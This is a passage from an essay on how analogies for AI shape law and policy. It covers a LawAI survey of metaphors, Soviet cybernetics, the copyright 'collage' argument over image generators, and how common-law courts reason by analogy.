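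Vagueness also has political uses. Groups that want different things can campaign together under a broad term such as "ethical AI" because nobody has said exactly what it means, according to LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a 55-item survey of analogies for AI by the legal researcher Matthijs Maas. An analogy with no stated purpose could also hold a coalition together. Some members might take the cane toads as proof of disaster and others as a reminder to be careful, and they would discover this disagreement if the analogy were labelled as evidence or illustration.

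### Analogies in law and policy

The survey includes comparisons similar to most of those discussed so far: AI as an animal, an evolutionary process, a stochastic parrot and the new electricity. It also lists AI as a brain, a weapon, a slave, a trick and a pollutant. LawAI argues that such comparisons influence a technology at every stage, from what engineers build and scholars study to which problems governments take up, which solutions they consider and how courts apply the law.

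Soviet campaigns in the early 1950s attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Official philosophers rejected the analogy between people and machines, and Soviet scientists came to see computers as tools to think with rather than machines that think. Soviet research shifted from humanlike thinking machines to managing large, complex systems. In the United States, by contrast, a military programme that began in 1983 spent $1 billion in pursuit of "machines that think". Early debates about nanotechnology drew heavily on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops.

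These cases show that metaphors and policies often go together, but not which comes first. The Soviet campaign was anti-American before it turned to metaphors, and people who already fear a technology will naturally compare it to asbestos. The survey cites the 2011 crime experiments but cautions that most people still wanted law and order when they read that crime was a virus.

In court, an analogy can decide which law applies. Artists and others who sued the makers of image generators called these systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the pictures they learned from. If so, the output looks a lot like copying. Critics replied that the models keep no such copies, and compared them instead to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. If that analogy holds, training may be fair use, or copyright law may not cover it at all.

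LawAI suggests that a metaphor cannot, in a sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. This is reasonable for an illustration, but the collage metaphor was used as an argument. It included a factual claim about what a model stores, and a court can ask experts whether that claim is true.

Common-law courts also come close to stating an analogy's role. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill because of a dead snail in her ginger beer. Along with the result, the court stated the principle that a manufacturer must take reasonable care if its product could foreseeably harm people who have no chance to examine it first. A later court applied this principle to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. Another refused to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew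 about the defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these cases to show how legal analogies work. A lift is not much like a bottle of ginger beer, but everyone in court knew which similarity mattered, and the losing side had good reason to look for a case where it was missing.

Legislators who call AI a product could say which similarity matters, for example that companies sell AI to people who can't inspect it. Product safety rules would then suit a chatbot that a customer buys, but not a system that does harm inside the company before anyone has sold it.
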